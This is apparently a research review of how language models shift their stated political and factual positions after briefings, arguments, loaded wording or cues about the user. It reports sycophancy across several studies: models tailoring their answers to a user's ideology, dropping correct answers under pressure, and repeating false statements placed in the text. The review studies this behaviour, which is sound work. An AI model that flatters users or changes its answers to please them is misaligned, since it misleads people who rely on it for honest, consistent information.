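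The simulated citizens seemed less hostile to their opponents after a text about pasta, but they may not have become friendlier. Four of the five items are accusations, so a model that simply gives lower numbers after a long text would also look less hostile. The "good reasons" item could show which explanation is right, since goodwill should raise its score and a general drift towards low numbers should lower it, but the team doesn't report it separately for the placebo runs.

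Gemini's answers after the political briefing suggest such a drift. Its agreement with the accusations fell by 1.67 points on average, and its agreement with the one charitable statement, "good reasons", fell by 0.12. We can apply the earlier method for separating a leaning from a habit of agreeing. Half the difference between these changes is a fall in hostility of about 0.77, and half their sum is a fall of about 0.89 in the tendency to agree with anything. The same calculation for people gives a fall in hostility of 0.76 and a small rise in the tendency to agree. So Gemini's hostility may have fallen by about as much as people's did. A single charitable statement is too little evidence to be sure, but this is one more reason to doubt the large ratios.

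No one has published placebo results for the policy questions, so some of GPT-5.1's 12 reversals, and some of its matches with people, could have come from adding any text at all rather than from the arguments in it.

### Are the personas stereotypes?

Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to what they call self-sycophancy, in which the model goes along with its own stereotype of the person it is playing rather than with the user. It follows that stereotype instead of reasoning from the briefing. A model with a strong stereotype of how Republicans talk about Democrats might reproduce it whatever the briefing contains, especially if the briefing evokes party politics.

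One piece of evidence is that GPT-5.1 reversed on 4 of the 5 items about opponents (80%) but only 12 of the 47 about policy (26%). The *p*-value for this difference is 0.027, but it would need to be below 0.0038 after correcting for the 13 tests the team ran. Without the item on which people didn't move, the counts are 3 of 4 and 12 of 47, and the *p*-value is about 0.07. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the difference fails the correction and rely more on their other experiments.

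In the most interesting of these tests, Wali and Tayyab replaced "those people" with the name of a party and left out the Independents. GPT-5.1's personas became harsher about the opposing party (+0.24) and much kinder about their own (−1.09), as stereotypical partisans would. Gemini's became kinder about the opposing party (−0.34) and harsher about their own (+0.42). Most of the items are accusations, so a rise means thinking worse of the party named. Unless Wali and Tayyab reversed the scoring for this test, which they don't mention, Gemini did roughly the opposite of what a partisan stereotype predicts, although they describe this as a stereotype of favouring one's own side. There are no human answers to the questions about one's own party, so we can't tell whether either model overshot or reversed on them.

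Naming the party also removed most of Gemini's overshoot. Its average change for the same Democrats and Republicans was about −1.5 when the question used "those people" and −0.34 when it named the opposing party. Much of the supposed failure may come from this vague wording, which participants could understand from the question's context but Gemini couldn't.

Gemini's results with altered personas also fit the stereotype explanation poorly. When the team swapped the Democratic and Republican labels and kept every other attribute the same, all the averages stayed between −1.5 and −1.9. Removing the party label still left about two thirds of the original change. If a stereotype about partisans were the main cause, removing the label should have reduced the change more.

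The team also argues that GPT-5.1's reversal is spread widely across personas, because 73.5% of the personas it could compare with their human counterparts reversed on at least one item. But the average persona reversed on 52.6% of the items where both it and its counterpart had moved, and a persona that moved at random would reverse on about 50%. This mostly shows that knowing how a persona moved is almost no help in predicting how its human counterpart did. The breakdown by demographic group is better evidence that no small group is responsible for the reversal, because GPT-5.1's average rose in every group except divorced and separated personas.

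A partisan stereotype remains a plausible explanation for GPT-5.1, although the large rise among its simulated Independents doesn't fit it. The explanation looks weak for Gemini. The team didn't run these experiments on Claude, Llama or DeepSeek. Wali and Tayyab say that answers alone can't show whether a model is retrieving a stereotype or has learned some other association that produces the same numbers.

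### Attempts to fix the personas

Wali and Tayyab tried four changes to the procedure. They report Gemini's results as multiples of the human result, −0.21, and the table converts these multiples back to points.

| Change | Model | Items reversed (of 5) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.1 | 4 | +0.50 |
| Show answers from other personas | GPT-5.1 | 1 | +0.17 |
| None | Gemini | 2 | −1.36 |
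| Show answers from other personas | Gemini | 1 | about −3.8 |
| Ask for written reasoning first | Gemini | 0 | about −1.2 |
| Put the persona before the briefing | Gemini | 0 | about −1.2 |
| Remove the party label | Gemini | 1 | about −0.9 |

Showing a persona what others in its group had said brought GPT-5.1 closer to people and sent Gemini much further away. The team's main conclusion here, that a fix that works for one model can't be assumed to work for another, is fair. They also conclude that nothing corrected both the direction and the size of the changes. The part about size depends on the unreversed "good reasons" item. With written reasoning, Gemini moved in the human direction on all five items. If its agreement with "good reasons" rose by one point, as people's did, its corrected change would be about 2.6 times the human one, not 5.7 times.

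Wali and Tayyab didn't try written reasoning on GPT-5.1, whose reversal is the most serious failure in the study. This leaves a large gap in the evidence for their claim that models cannot simulate how opinions respond to new information. They tested GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off and let it answer only with a single number. Many users would run it with reasoning on, which could make the result better or worse.

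Richer personas might also help. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) gave models long life stories instead of lists of attributes, and the resulting personas were biased for and against political groups about as strongly as people are. They measured opinions at one point in time, so they didn't test whether such personas would also change their minds realistically. For now, Wali and Tayyab advise checking a model against a small human deliberative poll before relying on it.

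### Readers compared with talkers

Even a perfect simulation of reading might fail this test, because the people also spent a long weekend talking to strangers. Nearly all of them (97%) rated the small-group discussions as valuable. Wali and Tayyab list this difference among their limitations, but it affects the meaning of all their labels. If Fishkin and colleagues are right that information alone changes few opinions, DeepSeek's near-zero change might be closer than any other model's to how people would react to the briefing. Fishkin and colleagues also expect information alone to backfire among partisans, which would make GPT-5.1's reversal look more human. Wali and Tayyab, however, cite an experiment by Wood and Porter that found essentially no backfire across 52 issues and 10,100 people. Neither source tested these briefings.

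The discussions probably matter most for the questions about political opponents. A man from Wisconsin told one of the organisers that he hadn't known who in his group was a Democrat and who was a Republican, and that this made it easier to listen. Reading a briefing about tax rates or visas doesn't provide that experience.

An experiment on real people offers some support for separating the two kinds of question. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from earlier deliberative polls, including nine from America in One Room in 2019, with one of six chatbots. Their views on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as those of the original deliberators, while people who chatted about travel showed no such pattern. But the gap between the parties, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, didn't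 narrow after the chats. It seems that information and argument can move people's policy views in much the same direction as deliberation does, but that bringing the parties together may require discussion with other citizens in person.

This evidence is indirect, because talking to a chatbot for ten minutes differs from reading a briefing. Still, it suggests that the policy questions are the fairer part of Wali and Tayyab's test, and they published least about those questions. A much better standard for the models would be a group of people who read the briefing and answered the same 72 questions at home, which would also cost far less than bringing 526 voters to Dallas.

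## Does the direction depend on the policy domain?

A briefing can raise a model's support for one policy and lower it for another, as seems to have happened with oil drilling and the DREAM Act. Facts about energy may affect models differently from facts about immigration. But models' positions on these subjects also differ before the briefing, and that alone can make their support move in opposite directions.

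### Where models start

In their comparison of training data with political stances, Ceron and colleagues scored three small open model families in eight policy areas, from −1 (always opposed) to +1 (always in favour). The models generally supported a larger welfare state, stronger environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, which covers civil rights and protection for minorities. They opposed restrictive migration policy, free-market economic policy and spending restraint. Pythia, the oldest family, instead leaned slightly towards restricting migration and had no clear position on foreign policy or spending. On law and order, every model except Pythia leaned only very weakly.

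A model can have a weak score for a whole policy area and still hold firm positions on individual provisions, because the score is an average over many statements. For example, a model that firmly supports longer prison sentences and firmly opposes more surveillance would score near zero on law and order. It would still have a strong position on either provision before reading a briefing about it.

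In July and August 2026, before the Swedish election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six large commercial models write essays, speeches, letters and similar texts about 107 policy propositions (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). Another model classified each text, and the team averaged the results on a scale from −2 (argues only against) to +2 (argues only in favour). Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large had similar patterns of scores. The GPT model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok 4.3 differed most from the others, particularly on migration, crime and gender.

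| Proposition | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Permit life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |

The positive scores are not good evidence of support, because the wording of a prompt can invite a text in favour. One of the team's "neutral" prompts, for example, asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The last two rows show the effect of such wording, as the other five models wrote in favour of both a third legal gender and repealing the existing gender law, which point in opposite political directions.

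Here too we can separate a model's leaning from its habit of writing in favour of whatever the prompt names, but only roughly, because the two propositions aren't exact opposites. The habit is similar in Grok (0.73) and the other five models (0.81), but Grok leans 1.19 towards the conservative side, while the others lean only 0.02 towards the more liberal side. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the scores themselves, and Grok would probably start from a different position than its competitors if the models were given a briefing on migration or gender.

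### How a starting point limits movement

A rating of 9 on a 0–10 scale can rise by only 1 point but fall by 9, so even a perfectly balanced briefing can lower the average rating. Suppose the facts in favour have more influence in half of all runs and push the rating up by 2 points, while the facts against have more influence in the other half and push it down by 2. A policy that starts at 9 would then be rated 10 in half the runs, because the scale stops there, and 7 in the other half, for an average of 8.5.

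| Rating before | Half of runs | Other half | Average after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 (limit of the scale) | 7 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 (limit of the scale) | 1.5 | +0.5 |

If a model rates a welfare measure 9 and a deportation measure 1, balanced facts will lower its support for the first and raise its support for the second. A researcher might report this as a difference between welfare and migration, or as a general move to the right, although the model responded to both sets of facts in the same way, by moving toward the middle of the scale.

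Yes/no answers have the same problem, even when the model isn't at the end of the scale. If *p* is the probability of "support", the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and a simple, plausible assumption is that an argument shifts them by a fixed amount. Starting from a probability of 50%, adding 1 to the log-odds gives 73% and subtracting 1 gives 27%, a change of 23 points either way. Starting from 95%, the same shifts give 98% and 87%, so equally strong arguments for and against produce a rise of 3 points and a fall of 8.

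Models often start with strong positions. When Triedman and Shmatikov asked about controversial issues without giving any arguments, models gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. All five models that completed the full test started on the "pro" side of most issues, which Triedman and Shmatikov think is probably why arguments often moved models further in the negative direction than in the positive one. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini started mostly on the "con" side of the ten issues they answered, and Triedman and Shmatikov also use these starting points to explain the two models' lopsided shifts.

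One possible correction is to divide each shift by the distance left to the end of the scale, so that a rise from 9 to 9.5 out of 10 counts as 50%. This becomes erratic near the ends, where a rise from 9.8 to 10 would count as 100%. Comparing provisions with similar starting ratings is safer.

### Two policies and four backers

*Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared an economic policy, a shared digital customs platform to simplify export paperwork for small firms, with a security policy, a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents such as ransomware attacks. Both policies promised technical help and left national powers unchanged. Each description ended by saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat rated each version ten times on a scale from 0 to 100.

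This table shows average approval for three of the backers, worked out from Chupilkin's overall averages and the reported differences between the two policies. (The difference for DeepSeek with US backing isn't reported, but its average over both policies was 85.)

| Model | US: customs | US: cyber | China: customs | China: cyber | Russia: customs | Russia: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 81 | 69 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
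| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 | 72 | 64 | 45 | 71 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81 | 89 | 54 | 46 | 32 | 40 |
| DeepSeek Chat | – | – | 80 | 90 | 77 | 85 |

GPT-5, Claude and Gemini gave both policies lower scores when China or Russia backed them than when the US did. The direction was therefore the same in both domains, but the size of the gap differed. Claude rated the Russian-backed customs platform 1 point below the US-backed one, and the Russian-backed cyber platform 29 points below the US-backed one.

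The direction did depend on the model when the backer stayed the same and the policy changed. With Russia as the backer, Claude rated the cyber platform 28 points lower than the customs platform, while Gemini and DeepSeek rated it about 8 points higher. With China as the backer, Claude and Gemini rated the cyber platform lower and DeepSeek rated it higher. GPT-5 rated it lower too, but by too little to rule out chance. Someone who tested only Claude would conclude that foreign rivals' support is particularly damaging to security policies, which is nearly the opposite of what DeepSeek's ratings suggest.

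These results concern an endorsement cue in the last sentence, which doesn't describe what the policy does, so the experiment can't show how facts change a model's support in either domain. The cue may still carry some information, because a reader could reasonably worry more about Russian involvement in sharing cyber alerts than in export forms. Chupilkin accepts that trust can be relevant to whether a policy works, and objects mainly to models making this judgement unasked and without disclosing it.

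Every version had a backer, so we also can't tell whether US support raised the scores or Chinese and Russian support lowered them. Because each domain had only one policy, any difference between the domains could be specific to customs forms and ransomware alerts.

Asking for a short justification changed some scores about as much as changing the policy did. DeepSeek's average for Russian-backed policies fell from 81 to 48, and Gemini's rose from 36 to 52. A difference between domains that appears when models give only a number may therefore disappear when they also give a justification.

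### Claims of fact, value and policy

Models might also respond less like humans to arguments about policies than to arguments about other subjects. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other, from the same discussion, hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3, played the original poster and judged whether each reply changed "their" view.

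The models did only slightly better than guessing. Half of the replies had succeeded, and the models were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Chen and colleagues divided the original posts into claims of fact (28%), value (45%) and policy (27%). The type of claim had no measurable effect on how well models agreed with people, or on whether they erred by giving in too easily or resisting too much. This also held when the models predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers.

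This is weak evidence against the idea that policy questions are a special case, because agreement was so low for every type of claim that there was little room for one type to score lower. The "policy" category includes rules of everyday behaviour as well as laws, and it doesn't distinguish between domains such as tax and migration. The test also doesn't measure whether support rises or falls, because every reply argues against the post, whichever side the post takes. GPT-5.1's personas reversed more often on questions about political opponents than on policy. The two results are compatible, because questions about opponents are a separate type.

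### Three reasons why domains might differ

Different starting points are the simplest explanation, and the arithmetic above shows that they could produce opposite shifts on their own.

The briefings may also differ in content. A text on carbon taxes might have strong facts in favour and weak ones against, and a text on visas the reverse. Making every briefing two-sided doesn't solve this, because the two sides may not be equally strong. The kind of reason matters too. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with Qwen and Llama models about 62 political propositions over five turns. The users defended the same position with left-wing or right-wing reasoning. One might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and another because the state is overreaching. When the position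 was conservative, the models accepted the argument in 37% of the final turns if the user reasoned from the left and in 11% if the user reasoned from the radical right. If a briefing on tax mentions workers and one on policing mentions order, that difference may affect the shift more than the subject does.

Elbouanani and colleagues found the gap between left-wing and right-wing users in nearly all the topic areas they examined. It was largest for propositions about authority and international affairs. The topic therefore seems to have affected the size of the gap much more than its direction.

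Another possible explanation is training data, which may make a model more receptive to some arguments than others. To test this, Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of the same model on political articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. The Wikipedia copy of Qwen3-8B accepted arguments from left-wing users 13.1 percentage points more often than those from right-wing users. In the Grokipedia copy, the gap was −1.2 points. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia. Only the articles differed, so this is good causal evidence that training data can change how a model reacts to political arguments. The correlations found by Ceron and colleagues couldn't establish this. But the results combine all topics, so they don't show that training data causes the differences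 between topics.

Developers may also train models to be careful about particular subjects. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on reparations for slavery in 74% of runs and on legal abortion in 38%, while the other models hardly ever refused. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that this was deliberate. Such training can cause strange shifts in sensitive domains. On 26 issues, Opus 4 moved in the opposite direction to the one-sided arguments it was given, which they attribute to its refusals. Suppose a model refuses in 80% of runs and supports a policy in 10%. If arguments against the policy end the refusals, the model might then support it in 20% of runs and oppose it in 80%. The share of runs in which it supports the policy would have doubled, even though it now mostly opposes the policy.

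These explanations overlap because training also determines a model's starting position. The useful question is whether training affects how a model responds to facts in ways that its starting position doesn't explain.

### What experiment would tell them apart?

Part of Triedman and Shmatikov's design is useful here. They used the same mixtures of arguments for 107 issues in 11 topic areas, and also asked about each issue without arguments. Models changed sides most readily on education and on law and order. Weak starting positions might explain the result for law and order, since small open models had little leaning on that topic in another study, but the two studies used different models and questions. The score for each topic also doesn't show the direction of the change, and the arguments came from real debates, so they may have been more persuasive on some topics than on others.

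Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to standardised briefings. They created 450 short events across the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' hourly earnings rise by 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving operations out of the city. The team tested the effect of adding a user's identity or opinion, but all 13 models always saw the event, so the experiment couldn't measure the event's effect. It could do so if the team also asked for each model's position before showing the event.

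A better experiment could combine these designs and add three controls:

- **Match the starting points.** In every domain, choose provisions that the model rates low, middling and high. Choose them with one set of runs and measure the starting ratings with another. Otherwise some provisions will qualify as "high" only through a lucky run, and their ratings will fall the next time whatever the briefing contains.
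- **Use facts that fit any domain.** A cost of $2 billion a year, 10,000 new jobs or a two-year delay could apply to a border scheme, a rail line or a school programme. Attaching the same facts to provisions in each domain keeps the content as similar as possible.
- **Change the training.** Train copies of an open model on contrasting articles about migration only, then give each copy the briefings on migration and on tax. Compare provisions that the copies rate similarly at the start, because the training will probably move their starting positions too.

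If the differences between domains disappear once the starting points match, limited room to move is probably the cause. If they remain after matching but disappear when every domain has the same facts, the content of the original briefings was responsible. Differences that remain under both controls would suggest that training is the cause, particularly if the copies trained on different migration articles respond differently to the migration briefings but not to the tax ones. Refusals need to be counted separately throughout, since they could be mistaken for any of these results.

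The experiment would also need many provisions per domain. Suppose the shifts for provisions in the same domain have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 20 provisions in each of two domains, the difference between the domains' average shifts has a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.6 points. With one provision in each, the margin is about ±2.8 points, and asking the model the same question thousands of times wouldn't reduce it.

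## Is it the facts that move a model, or the wording around them?

Suppose a state with 10 million residents is considering free bus travel for under-18s, which would cost $240 million a year. In one briefing, the state would "invest $24 a year per resident in young people's travel". In another, it would "make taxpayers spend $2.4 billion over ten years on teenagers' bus rides". Both figures are correct, and a reader who knows the population can convert one into the other. If a model rates the policy 7 out of 10 after the first briefing and 6 after the second, the size of the cost can't explain the difference.

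Whoever writes a briefing chooses which facts to include. A briefing about buses for young people, for example, might leave out how many of them would use the buses. A briefing may also contain terms that one side prefers, such as "invest" or "make taxpayers spend", and hints about the answer the asker wants. All of these could change a model's stated support, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that changed the question or the user rather than a briefing.

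### Loaded terms

The main experiment on terms comes from *Framing the Narrative*. The team registered its predictions and methods before collecting data, then tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Qwen 3.6 27B and Mistral Large. It later added three closed models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna. The questions covered ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

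To test the effect of terminology, the team wrote each question in two versions that differed only in partisan vocabulary. For example, one question proposed British military assistance either to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation". The models either rated their agreement on a five-point scale or wrote answers of up to 50 words, which three of the tested open-weight models then scored on the same scale.

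The open-weight models' answers to the two versions differed by 0.88 points on average, more than a fifth of the scale's range. All ten models moved towards the side whose terms the question used. The open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of the pairs, and the closed ones in 4.2%. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude and Gemini switched in at most 0.9%. The effect also varied by topic, averaging 1.10 points for questions about Gaza and 0.28 for questions about immigration.

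The team acknowledges that the terms do carry some content. "Unprovoked" is a claim about how the war began, and a reader who accepts it has a reason to favour helping Ukraine. The terms also appeared in the question itself. The effect might be smaller if they appeared in a briefing followed by a neutral question, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much. Wording also affects people's answers, but the team didn't ask people these questions, so we don't know whether models are unusually sensitive to it.

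### Which facts the text mentions

The same team also tested premises, meaning assumptions or claims that favour one side. The effect in the open-weight models was larger, at 1.22 points, but the way the team measured it makes it doubtful that this shows the choice of facts matters more than the choice of terms.

In the multiple-choice format, the models rated separate statements, for example that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, or that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from American workers. The team reversed the scores for statements like the second, so that a high score always favoured the same side, and then compared the averages.

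A model could reasonably agree with both statements. If it rates each 4 out of 5, the first scores 4 and the second scores 2 after reversal, which gives a "premise effect" of 2 points although the model's view of immigration hasn't changed. More generally, the model's leaning cancels out of this comparison, leaving twice its tendency to agree. The open-weight models' effects in this format ranged from 0.37 to 1.26 points, so a tendency to agree that raised each rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points would be enough to produce them. The test of terms doesn't have this problem, because both versions present the same proposal.

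In the written format, the premise was part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that answers this will list ways immigration might do so, and the judges will score the text as hostile to immigration. Asking such a question is close to asking for advocacy, and nearly every model will argue for either side when asked. The team warns that both formats may measure agreement with the premise rather than a change of position on policy.

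### Following an argument

A more direct way to test one-sided content is to keep the question the same and add an argument. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, did this with the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about politics and morals. GPT-4 wrote one argument for and one against each statement. Four older models then chose "the correct opinion" on a scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2), ten times per condition. These are the averages when the argument was in the same message as the question:

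| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

All four models agreed more after a supporting argument than after a refuting one. Compared with no argument, though, not every model moved toward the side argued. Supporting arguments barely affected DeepSeek, and Llama's agreement rose after both kinds, by 0.88 points after supporting arguments and 0.38 after refuting ones. On average, an argument raised Llama's agreement by about 0.63, and the side it took added or subtracted only 0.25. When Kaur instead sent the argument as a second message, after Llama had given its first answer, refuting arguments lowered its agreement, from −0.29 to −0.62.

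Kaur concludes that the models have a sycophantic tendency, but a reasonable reader would also move towards a good argument. Kaur's prompts did not state the user's own opinion. The strength of an argument also affected how often models moved with it, which is easier to explain if they were responding to its content.

The reply is only partly convincing. Mistral's average differed by 1.37 points depending on which of two arguments it had just read, both of which another language model could write on request. A reader who already knows the usual case for and against a policy has little reason to move that far after rereading one side. But the model may know an argument and still not consider it when giving a quick rating, so reading it could improve the answer.

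These results don't distinguish between the two explanations, because every argument offered both a reason and a hint. A study that could do so would need texts that are equally well worded but differ in truth or relevance. A reader who responds to reasons should move further after a true and relevant text than after a false or irrelevant one, while a reader who only looks for hints should move equally far after both.

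### Evidence and pressure

Researchers have run a similar test with factual questions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared two kinds of reply to a model's first answer. One only suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. The other supplied a reference note with evidence for the right answer. They tested four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about larger models.

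The pressure alone led Qwen3-8B to give up correct answers in 17% of cases, and the other three models in 50–74%. The evidence led the models to correct wrong answers in 54–64% of cases. When the team started the same note with "I think", presenting it as the user's own opinion, every model made fewer of these corrections. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the rate fell from 60% to 45%. If the models were only agreeing with the user, the user's own claim should have persuaded them at least as well as an anonymous note.

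Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found something similar in four much stronger models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). They took multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, added a claim in favour of one wrong option, and changed only who made the claim. A claim from the user had more influence than one from a neutral third party, but one from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, had much more influence than either. The models also followed a source more often as its stated record of accuracy improved.

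To separate the user's role as a source from the user's role as an audience, the team then varied whether the model expected the user or only an independent grader to see its answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which is hard to explain if the model was seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly a failure of an otherwise useful process: models change their answers in response to information in the prompt, but they give the user's word too much weight.

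A small shift may therefore not be a sign of good judgement. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%, so Opus looks far less sycophantic. But Opus was also far less likely to change its answer when a credible source made the suggestion, even when the suggestion was right (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet). Training can create the same problem. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, it gave in 33 percentage points less often, but its use of good evidence fell by about 50 points. A model that barely reacts to a briefing may have weighed the facts and found them minor, or its developer may have made it reluctant to change any answer.

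Researchers can't check a model's support for free bus travel against a right answer, as they can with a factual question, so it is harder to tell when the model should have changed its mind. *BASIL* (2025) offers a possible solution, which is to compare the change in a model's answer with the change that the rules of probability would justify given the evidence. This doesn't require knowing the truth, and it can show whether a model moved too far or too little. It works best for predictions, such as whether free travel would increase bus use. How much a state should pay for such an increase is partly a question of values, which probability can't settle.

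### How answers vary with the user

Hints about what the user wants seem to matter more on political questions. Another part of *Framing the Narrative* placed a short biography of the user before a neutral survey question. The answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open-weight models, by 0.68 in GPT-6 Luna and by 0.61 in Claude Haiku 5.5. This test left out Falcon 3, which was too expensive to run, and Gemini, which gave too few usable answers. The user's race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects, so the models were mainly reacting to the stated ideology rather than inferring ideology from demographics.

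Real users rarely introduce themselves as "a liberal in my 40s". *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) instead used 7,500 scripted conversations in which the user gradually revealed an opinion on a topic, asked the model for its view, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the users ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored all the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

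| Model | Answers that took a position: conservative user | Answers that took a position: liberal user | Average position: conservative user | Average position: liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | – | – |
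| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The table compares strongly conservative users with strongly liberal ones. Four models clearly moved towards the user, but from very different positions. Mistral told even strong conservatives that abortion should mostly be legal, and Grok leaned against legal abortion even with strong liberals. Claude mainly varied in whether it answered, and it gave too few answers to show whether its position changed. Scoring every refusal as a neutral 5 would make DeepSeek's large swing almost disappear from the averages.

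The conversations about abortion ended with a question on a topic the user hadn't raised, whether people should have free access to guns. By then, each model had estimated how conservative or liberal the user was, and the estimates closely matched the user's assigned views. Only Grok seemed to use its estimate when answering. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.08 for users who strongly opposed abortion and 4.46 for those who strongly supported abortion rights. It gave a bare "yes" to free access in 35% of its answers to the first group and never to the second. This result is less certain than the one for abortion, because one of the two judges gave a bare "yes" and a bare "no" the same score, and with that judge's scores alone, the effect is too small to distinguish from chance.

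A model can recognise a user's politics without changing its answers on every political topic. How much it adapts to the user also depends on whether the question has a settled answer. All six models adapted to the user's taste when the topic was pineapple on pizza, and all six condemned Nazism whatever the user thought. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave nearly the same answer to everyone, but Grok's average fell from 9.6 out of 10 for users who had revealed nothing to 6.8 for strong sceptics.

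Policy surveys mostly ask contested questions, where models have more freedom to adapt their answers. This may also explain why the audience made so little difference in the study by Shapira and colleagues, who told the models in both conditions that only factual correctness would count. But Timoneda's users stated their own opinions over several messages, and a briefing with a noticeable slant is a weaker hint of what the user thinks. Nobody seems to have measured how models react to that hint separately from the facts.

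These patterns can also change between versions of a model. In February 2026, Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3, which adapted to users on both sides. By July, Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives but gave liberals roughly neutral answers.

### When a text contradicts what the model learned

Whether a text is true can affect a model's response only if the model detects when the text is false. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes a clash between a text and a model's trained knowledge as one of three kinds of knowledge conflict. The other two are contradictions between parts of a text and contradictions within the model's trained knowledge.

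Experiments have had very different results when a text contradicts what a model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the text about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to how the false texts were written. Longpre's team swapped a name in an existing passage, which left details that no longer fitted, while Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the false answer. If this is right, the wording of a text affects whether a model accepts its facts.

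Jeripity Venkata then tested newer models with 450 simple questions, such as who directed a film, each with a confident false statement placed before it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered first and the false statement came in the next message, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. In this second format, all five models tested gave the false answer less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick gave it for 85% of obscure facts and 54% of famous ones.

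How often the models followed a false statement in a document depended on the instructions. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document, they followed the statement almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they did so 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. A model that repeats a false statement may therefore be reporting what the document says without accepting it as true.

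Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, ran a political version of this test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash. They asked about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and gave the models a passage containing the answer. Three other models judged whether the replies were faithful to the passage, impartial and suitably confident. The average score in the German test was 97% with accurate passages. It changed by no more than one percentage point when the team replaced a party's position with that of its most distant opponent, so the models reported the false position about as faithfully as the true one.

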